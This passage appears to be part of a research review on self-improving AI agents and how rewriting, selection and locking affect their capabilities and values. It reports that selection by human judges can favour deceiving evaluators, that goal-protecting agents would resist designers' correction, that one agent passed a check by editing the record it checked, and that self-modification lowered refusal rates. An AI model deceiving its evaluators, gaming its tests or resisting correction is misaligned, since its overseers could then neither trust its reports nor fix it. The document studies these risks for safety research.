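These results suggest that the most successful lineages would rewrite themselves until they found a very good design, then stop. This is an inference, because Harris does not compare lineages that stop at different times.

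Locking too early gives up later gains. A lineage that locks at a fitness of 1 has an exponent of 1, even if its ancestor could have led to a program with a fitness of 1.3. Never locking also limits growth. Under η-locking, unlocked programs lose at least a share η of their offspring to locked lines, so as a group they grow by a factor of at most (1 − η) × *f*\* per generation. If η is 0.1 and *f*\* is 1.3, that limit is 1.17, compared with 1.3 for the best locked line. Programs that still rewrite themselves therefore become rarer and rarer, even though rewriting produced every improvement.

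In the earlier invented example, an agent that acquired the capability gain and then stopped rewriting itself would no longer risk breaking itself, so it would grow by a factor of 1.10 per generation, faster than the ready agents (1.078) or the careful ones (1.098) with the same gain. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* describes a similar cycle in *E. coli*, in which the mutation rate rises during adaptation and falls afterwards.

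There may be no best time for a lineage to stop rewriting itself. In one of Harris's examples, the unlocked programs, which can still rewrite themselves, have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. Almost all programs are eventually locked, but lines that locked later, at a higher fitness, replace each earlier locked line. The few programs that are still unlocked produce all of these replacements. Programs that rewrite themselves could therefore become very rare in a population and still be the ancestors of its future members.

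Locking also assumes that a good design remains good. Lo and Zhao provide a way to estimate the cost if conditions change. In their basic model, one of two conditions occurs in each generation, and only individuals whose behaviour suits that condition reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members with each behaviour matches how often that behaviour succeeds. If a share *g* of its members has a behaviour that succeeds with probability *p*, the lineage's average logarithmic growth falls short of the best possible by

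*p* ln(*p*/*g*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *g*)).

Suppose a lineage fixed *g* at 0.5 when both conditions were equally common, and *p* then rose to 0.8. The shortfall is 0.19, so the lineage grows about 18% more slowly per generation than one that has adjusted. This loss would reduce an exponent of 1.3 to about 1.07. A lineage that kept rewriting itself to keep up with the change, and so maintained an exponent of 1.17, would then outgrow it.

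### Which values would a locked lineage keep?

A locked copy reproduces everything in its parent, so it would presumably keep whatever values its lineage had when it locked. This too is an inference, since Harris's model has no separate variable for what programs pursue or refuse to do. In the invented example, about 40% of the surviving ready lineages had changed values after 50 generations. If they all locked at that point, the altered values would persist without further rewriting. After its mutation rate returned to normal, the bacterial population Ara−2 likewise kept the mutations it had already gathered.

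If several lines lock with the same capability gain, those with and without a passenger change would both persist in Harris's infinite population. In a small population, chance would eventually eliminate one kind or the other. A line with a tolerated change that lowers fitness from 1.30 to 1.27 would fall behind a line without it by a factor of about ten in 100 generations. Selection would eventually remove the change, provided some line had the gain without it.

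Harris analyses one case of direct selection, in which fitness is the sum of a program's real usefulness and its skill at deceiving human evaluators. Harris assumes that programs pass on the two qualities independently. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, both qualities rise to the highest values they can reach. For example, if usefulness could add at most 1.0 to fitness and deception at most 0.3, the population would approach a fitness of 1.3 and be as deceptive as possible. Harris bases advice about testing AI systems on this result.

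The deception result depends on the assumption that deception does not make a program less useful or affect how it designs its successors. For example, if deceiving evaluators took up computing power that a program needed for its work, the highest total could involve less deception.

Harris also asks whether a very fit population would be useful to people. If expected usefulness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, average usefulness settles at the level expected of the fittest programs. This gives no protection if a single program could cause a catastrophe, because even a tiny remaining share of bad programs could then outweigh the benefits of all the others.

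### Small populations and shared code

Harris treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a lineage can shrink to any size and still recover. Suppose a lineage shrinks by 5% per generation for 30 generations while it explores, then locks at a fitness of 1.3. It falls to 21% of its original size but needs only about six more generations to recover. A real lineage that began with four agents would probably die out before it found an improvement. The theorems also describe only the long run, so they do not show how many generations a takeover would need.

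Agents in the model do not communicate, and lineages cannot copy or merge code. If lineages could copy or merge code, the rule that exponents never rise along a line of descent would no longer hold. Programs also cannot change how they design successors in response to their rivals or to people.

People set fitness in the model, but real agents might change the tests that determine it, a problem that *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises. A lineage could then lock in a high score it had not earned.

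### Agents that protect their goals

So far, programs have had no control over whether their values change, but a sufficiently capable agent might try to prevent such changes. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, which rank outcomes by desirability. An agent whose goal is to win chess games will win fewer if its future versions have a different goal.

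*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, gives three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, storing the whole function might take too many resources, or the agent might make itself value revenge to deter enemies. In other cases, Omohundro expects agents to study themselves closely and think carefully before any rewrite.

An agent that protects its goals resembles an antimutator only with respect to its values, because it still seeks to become more capable. If it could protect its goals perfectly without sacrificing anything else, it would find as many capability gains as other agents, and its values would not change.

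Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined mathematically when an agent would protect its goals. They compared three ways in which an agent could evaluate a rewrite:

| How the agent judges a rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the goals it will have afterwards | Gives itself a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| By its current goals, but without foreseeing how the rewrite will change its later choices | Is indifferent to rewriting, and may damage itself by accident |
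| By its current goals, foreseeing how its later choices will change | Makes only harmless rewrites |

A chess-playing agent of the first kind might replace its goal of winning with a function that always returns the highest score. An agent of the third kind would not, because it could foresee that the change would make it win fewer games.

Protecting goals has drawbacks even when it works. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that protects its goals would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified one. It might also rewrite itself to stop exploring, since exploration often lowers the results it expects. If it then stopped all rewriting, it would have locked itself, in Harris's terms.

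The proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that small errors of choice can accumulate. They consider an agent that values each future step at a fraction γ of the step before it, and whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, the value it can lose is as much as

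ε / γ^(*t* − 1),

up to the total value available, 1/(1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the total is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, 1.7 by step 50 and the full 10 by step 67. Because the agent gives little weight to the distant future, it may accept a rewrite that does great harm later. This is a worst case, where the agent can make any change to itself and nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues also found that mistaken beliefs, or a slightly wrong goal, do not cause losses that grow this way if the agent chooses perfectly.

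### What does it cost to check a successor?

To protect its goals, an agent needs to check each successor before handing over control. Proof would give the strongest assurance, and the agent would want to prove that everything its successor proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that an agent cannot prove this even about its own reasoning. The agent might avoid this problem by restricting which parts of its code it can rewrite.

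Testing is more practical but can be expensive. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, calculated how many test runs are necessary to confirm that a new version of an agent is better. In the worst case, the expected number is at least

*Z* / (10*u*),

where *Z* is the current agent's failure rate and *u* is the gap between its average score and a perfect one. At a fixed failure rate, this minimum grows tenfold whenever the gap shrinks to a tenth. Checking thus becomes more expensive as the remaining improvements become smaller, which would give a careful agent another reason to stop rewriting itself.

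Strict checks can also reject good changes. Cai and colleagues generated 288 modifications to an agent that solved data-science problems. In later tests, roughly a third of them appeared to meet a target for improving performance without changing too much else. The original check, which used 48 tasks, had approved only two. The one-third estimate is quite uncertain, but further tests confirmed that at least one rejected modification was a real improvement. These checks measured task performance. A check on an agent's goals might need even more evidence, because a change in goals may show up only in unusual situations.

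*A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence* describes a similar disadvantage in viruses. An antimutator variant of poliovirus copies its genome more accurately but is less fit because it copies more slowly. When the researchers selected viruses for speed, they indirectly selected for higher mutation rates. Developers who choose agents for fast improvement might likewise select against careful checking.

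A simple calculation shows when checking helps a lineage to spread. Suppose that a lineage without checks loses a share *h* of its growth to harmful rewrites, while checks would prevent this loss but cost a share *c* of its growth. The cost includes computing time and any good rewrites that the checks reject. Checking pays if

*c* < *h*.

About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewriting attempts produced no working agent, so a quick test for broken code would easily add more to a lineage's growth than it took away. A check on values would not have this benefit if evaluators do not notice value changes, because the changes would then not reduce a lineage's growth, and *h* would be zero. If an agent gave up 2% of its growth to prevent them, its lineage would halve in size about every 34 generations relative to that of an otherwise equal agent that did not. Selection would therefore work against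 the check, though the agent might still consider it worthwhile because it cares about its goals and not only about how many descendants it leaves.

Some agents might avoid the problem by refusing to improve themselves. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have reason to hold back if it could not ensure that the improved version shared its goals. According to Salib, its choice depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the danger might go ahead, but Salib considers the safer orders much more likely. Some improvements, such as running the same program on faster hardware, would pose little danger to an agent's goals.

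Selection could favour the few agents that rewrite themselves even if most do not. Suppose a million agents stay at a fitness of 1 while a single agent rewrites itself and has an exponent of 1.17. In Harris's model, its descendants would outnumber the rest after about 88 generations. But a lineage starting from one agent could easily die out by chance, and people could refuse to give it more computing power. Agents' reluctance to rewrite themselves would therefore limit the spread of self-modification only if nearly all of them shared it, or if the people who allocate computing power supported it.

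## Can capability gains be kept without the rewriting tendency and the value changes?

Developers who do not want to rely on agents' reluctance to rewrite themselves could allow the rewriting, keep the capability gains and discard the other changes that came with them. To prevent those changes from hitchhiking on a gain, developers would have to either spread the gain beyond the lineage where it arose or select against the value changes that arose alongside it. In nature, sex does the first, because recombination can move a helpful mutation into cells that lack the mutator.

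### Mutators in yeast that mate

Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, so researchers can compare the two. In *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, about half of the cells in each starting population were mutators, which mutated roughly 60 times as fast as the rest. The populations then grew for about 150 generations. The sexual ones formed spores and mated about every 30 generations.

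| Population | When cells have one copy of each gene | What happened to the mutators | Estimated selection per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asexual, two gene copies | Never | Rose in all ten populations | 2.3% in favour |
| Asexual, one gene copy | Always | Fell in all ten populations | 3.1% against |
| Sexual | As spores, before mating | Fell in every population | 7.0% against |

The successful mutators had spread by hitchhiking with beneficial mutations. At the start, they grew about as fast as normal cells with two gene copies, but mutators sampled later were about 9% fitter.

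Theory predicts the decline in the sexual populations, but the decline in the asexual cells with one copy of each gene was unexpected. Recombination cannot explain it because these cells never mated, but harmful mutations can, because the cells have no second copy to mask them. Sexual yeast also passes through a stage with single copies, and the researchers concluded that the harm from mutations at that stage was enough to explain the decline in the sexual populations. Their results therefore agree with the theory but do not isolate the effect of recombination.

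Once recombination removes a mutator's advantage, the mutator dies out because of its harmful mutations. AI developers remove much of the equivalent harm by testing. In the invented example, a good test almost erased the careful agents' advantage over equally capable ready agents. If agents in that population shared every gain, the ready agents would stop becoming more common, but selection would hardly reduce their share.

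### How agents share improvements

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents learn from one another's rewrites. In each round, the system chooses two parent agents that score well and solve different tasks from the other agents. It gives both a shared record of their code changes, a task that each failed, and logs of what went wrong. Each parent then uses this record to rewrite its own code.

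Weng and colleagues compared this with a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each agent learned only from its own history. Both systems used the same language models and produced the same number of agents. The best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench tasks with sharing and 56.7% without it. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

The records of the SWE-bench runs suggest why. Weng and colleagues identified nine new tool functions that had driven improvement. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them. The best agent in the system without sharing had five, although other branches of its family tree had discovered the remaining four. The first agent drew on 17 earlier agents and the second on nine.

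Sharing also helped with repairs. Weng and colleagues put faults into an agent's code and paired it with a working agent. Fixing a fault took 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five for an agent working alone.

These results weaken the third condition for hitchhiking. A careful agent in such a group could acquire gains that a ready agent had found without its habit of frequent rewriting. This is an inference, because the outer program decided when each agent rewrote itself, and all the agents did so equally often.

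The main weakness of sharing is that it can also spread unwanted changes. Weng and colleagues' agents see one another's complete code changes, so an agent that draws on 17 ancestors could pick up side effects from any of them. Value changes that arose in one lineage could then spread to others. Weng and colleagues did not measure values, but they warn that the process could introduce changes that conflict with what people intend.

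A system could reduce this risk by sharing only descriptions of changes. In *MetaShare* (2026), agents exchange short descriptions of tested changes, such as "add retry logic for malformed JSON", and their measured effect on the score. The receiving agent then writes its own version. Such a description is unlikely to carry the first agent's rewriting habits or the side effects of its code, though the new version could have its own side effects.

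### Taking the gain and leaving the rest

Developers themselves can also move improvements between agents. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains held up outside the conditions that produced them. With o3-mini, the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench solved 33.0% of tasks, compared with 23.0% for the original scaffold. The gains also carried over to new tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, and the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original.

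Zhang and colleagues moved the whole scaffold in all these tests. Moving it to a new model would discard any unwanted changes in the old model's weights but keep every change in the scaffold's instructions, tools and workflow.

The tendency to rewrite is easier to remove when a separate program does the rewriting. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes AIDE², a system that collects successful rewrites of a research agent without changing the program that makes them. A developer could switch off that program and use the improved agent, but any value changes already in the agent would remain.

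To avoid the rewriting tendency and the value changes, a developer could add only the useful changes to the original agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested how well this preserves capability. They identified two groups of related changes in each of eight evolved agents, all running on GPT-5.4. They added each group separately to the original agent and ran every version eight times on a set of banking or command-line tasks.

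In six of the eight cases, the complete evolved agent was more reliable than the original agent with either group of changes alone. In one command-line case, the original agent succeeded 69.9% of the time. Adding one group of changes alone lowered this to 69.1%, and adding the other alone lowered it to 68.0%. The complete evolved agent succeeded 72.6% of the time. A developer who had tested the two groups separately would probably have rejected both.

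Even so, the better group kept more than half of the gain in all four banking cases and in two of the four command-line cases. In two of the banking cases, it did better than the complete agent. Average success rates varied by roughly two to five points between runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Extraction can lose gains that depend on several changes working together. It also cannot remove a value change caused by the useful change itself, and AFlow's drop in refusals may be an example. Wang and colleagues measured only task performance, so we cannot tell from their results how often extraction would leave value changes behind.

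A gain stored in a model's weights is even harder to separate from unwanted changes. Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, but this blends the unwanted differences along with the useful ones. They can also distil one model into another by training the second on selected outputs from the first, but this can lose capability, as it did when Hintze distilled a small model into a new one.

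Training the new model only on harmless outputs might not protect its values either, since training on harmless puzzles reduced refusals in Absolute Zero. These conclusions about merging and distillation are inferences, because neither Hintze's experiment nor the Absolute Zero experiment tested whether capability gains can be separated from value changes.

### Confining what an agent can rewrite

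Developers could instead limit what an agent can rewrite from the start, much as Hintze confined mutation to one part of a genome. They might let the agent edit its tools but not its weights, its standing instructions or the program that tests it.

Some systems already limit what agents can change. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the program that selects them. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a part that no agent can change, which would evaluate the rest of the system and could halt it. This part would also need trustworthy information, because an agent can defeat a check without changing its code. The agent that defeated the test for invented tool results edited only the record that the code checked.

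Limits on rewriting do not necessarily prevent large gains. Wang and colleagues tested four self-improvement methods on two coding agents, one that could change its source code and one that could change only outer layers such as its instructions, skills and settings. On banking tasks, two of the methods raised the restricted agent's reliability by 5.9 and 6.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 and 5.2 points for the unrestricted agent. The other two methods made the restricted agent slightly less reliable on both kinds of task in the study. The agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the restriction.

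That restriction would do little to protect an agent's aims, because it leaves the instructions open to change. Protecting the aims would require restricting changes to the instructions, but that might not be enough. Shao and colleagues saw refusals fall after changes to memory or workflow alone, and an agent studied by Das and colleagues weakened its privacy protection by rewriting a tool.

Tools from outside can also be harmful. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 test cases, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools for an agent. Even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time. Accepting the projects may reflect poor security skills rather than altered values, but it still gives the agent a tool that can do harm.

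Confinement's main weakness is therefore that no single part of an agent contains its aims. Developers can limit which files can change, but an agent's behaviour depends on how its weights, instructions, memory, tools and workflow act together. Tighter limits would protect more of that behaviour but leave fewer places to find capability gains.

### Selecting for better values

If developers cannot prevent value changes, they could try to select against them. This would break the fifth condition for hitchhiking, but only if the evaluators can tell good values from bad ones.

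In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Jonathan Eicher examined what happens when evaluators can do this only imperfectly. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two scores. The signal measures how good the belief looks in a test, and the true value measures its effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive but its true value is negative. Models that do better on the test are more likely to be parents of the next generation.

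The correlation between the two scores, ρ, describes how well the test tracks true value. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This makes 25% of beliefs deceptive when test results are unrelated to true value (ρ = 0) and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. At ρ = 0, selection raised the average share to 35% because it favoured beliefs that looked good, about half of which were harmful. Only a perfect test (ρ = 1) eliminated deceptive beliefs every time.

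In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from a beneficial, a neutral and a deceptive group. On average, the beneficial and deceptive groups looked equally good in tests. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, about 32% were counted as deceptive at the end. This overstates the increase, because the 32% also includes harmful beliefs from the other two groups that looked good in tests.

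Eicher then tried several remedies:

- Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself. The average true value fell by 0.060 on the simulation's scale.
- Making evaluators gradually better at recognising true value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell by 0.101.
- Combining both remedies with mutation, which randomly replaced some beliefs, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points. It raised true value by 0.122 and had no clear effect on test scores.

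Mutation may have offset the loss in test scores from stricter evaluation, since mutation alone raised scores by 0.150. It also produces new beliefs, some better than the old ones, that improved tests can select. Self-rewriting could likewise help improve agents' values if evaluators could recognise the improvements. But Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the results do not show which combination mattered. Eicher could improve the simulation's evaluators by raising ρ, but developers have no such setting and would have to find a better test of values, which is the difficult part.

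Selection by human judges can favour deception along with usefulness, so Harris provisionally suggests that developers base selection on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. A system would then gain nothing from impressing a human judge. Harris also recommends limiting how much any system can gain, because the model's guarantees that fitness will stay high depend on such a limit.

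Harris acknowledges that an objective test would not stop agents from exploiting flaws in the test. An objective test of capability alone would also leave passenger changes in place. To remove those, developers would need an objective test of values, and would again face the problem of making it track true value.

### Repairing values afterwards

Developers could also accept an improved agent whose values have changed and then try to restore the original ones. Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs on several of their agents. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as reference material and decide each case independently. For the AFlow workflow, they added a safety reminder to the step that combined several answers.

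| Agent | Measure | Before repair | After repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent, with its own memories | Malware requests refused | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Agents with handwritten memories | Unsafe actions | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| AFlow | Malware requests refused | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Each repair reversed only about a quarter of the loss caused by the change. Shao and colleagues also gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below its original level.

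Anthropic has had more success with training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where the models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

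A second set of examples, in which an AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, had about one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set. The model trained on it did equally well on the original tests and better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

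Training directly on situations like those in a test can make the test misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than later models that Anthropic trained differently. In Eicher's terms, such training weakens the link between the test signal and true value, so developers who select on that test may choose an agent whose values have hardly improved.

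It is also uncertain how long a repair lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements persisted when they trained models further, but this training rewarded harmless behaviour. They did not test whether the improvements would survive repeated self-modification for capability, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it.

If agents continue to rewrite themselves, developers may have to repeat the repair after every round, and a weak repair would still leave a large gap between an agent's refusal rate and its original rate. As an invented example, suppose each round lowers the refusal rate by 10 percentage points and each repair closes a quarter of the total gap. The gap left after each repair would grow until it settled at 30 points, where each new round would widen it to 40 and the repair would bring it back to 30.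 A repair that closed 90% of the gap would hold it to about 1 point.
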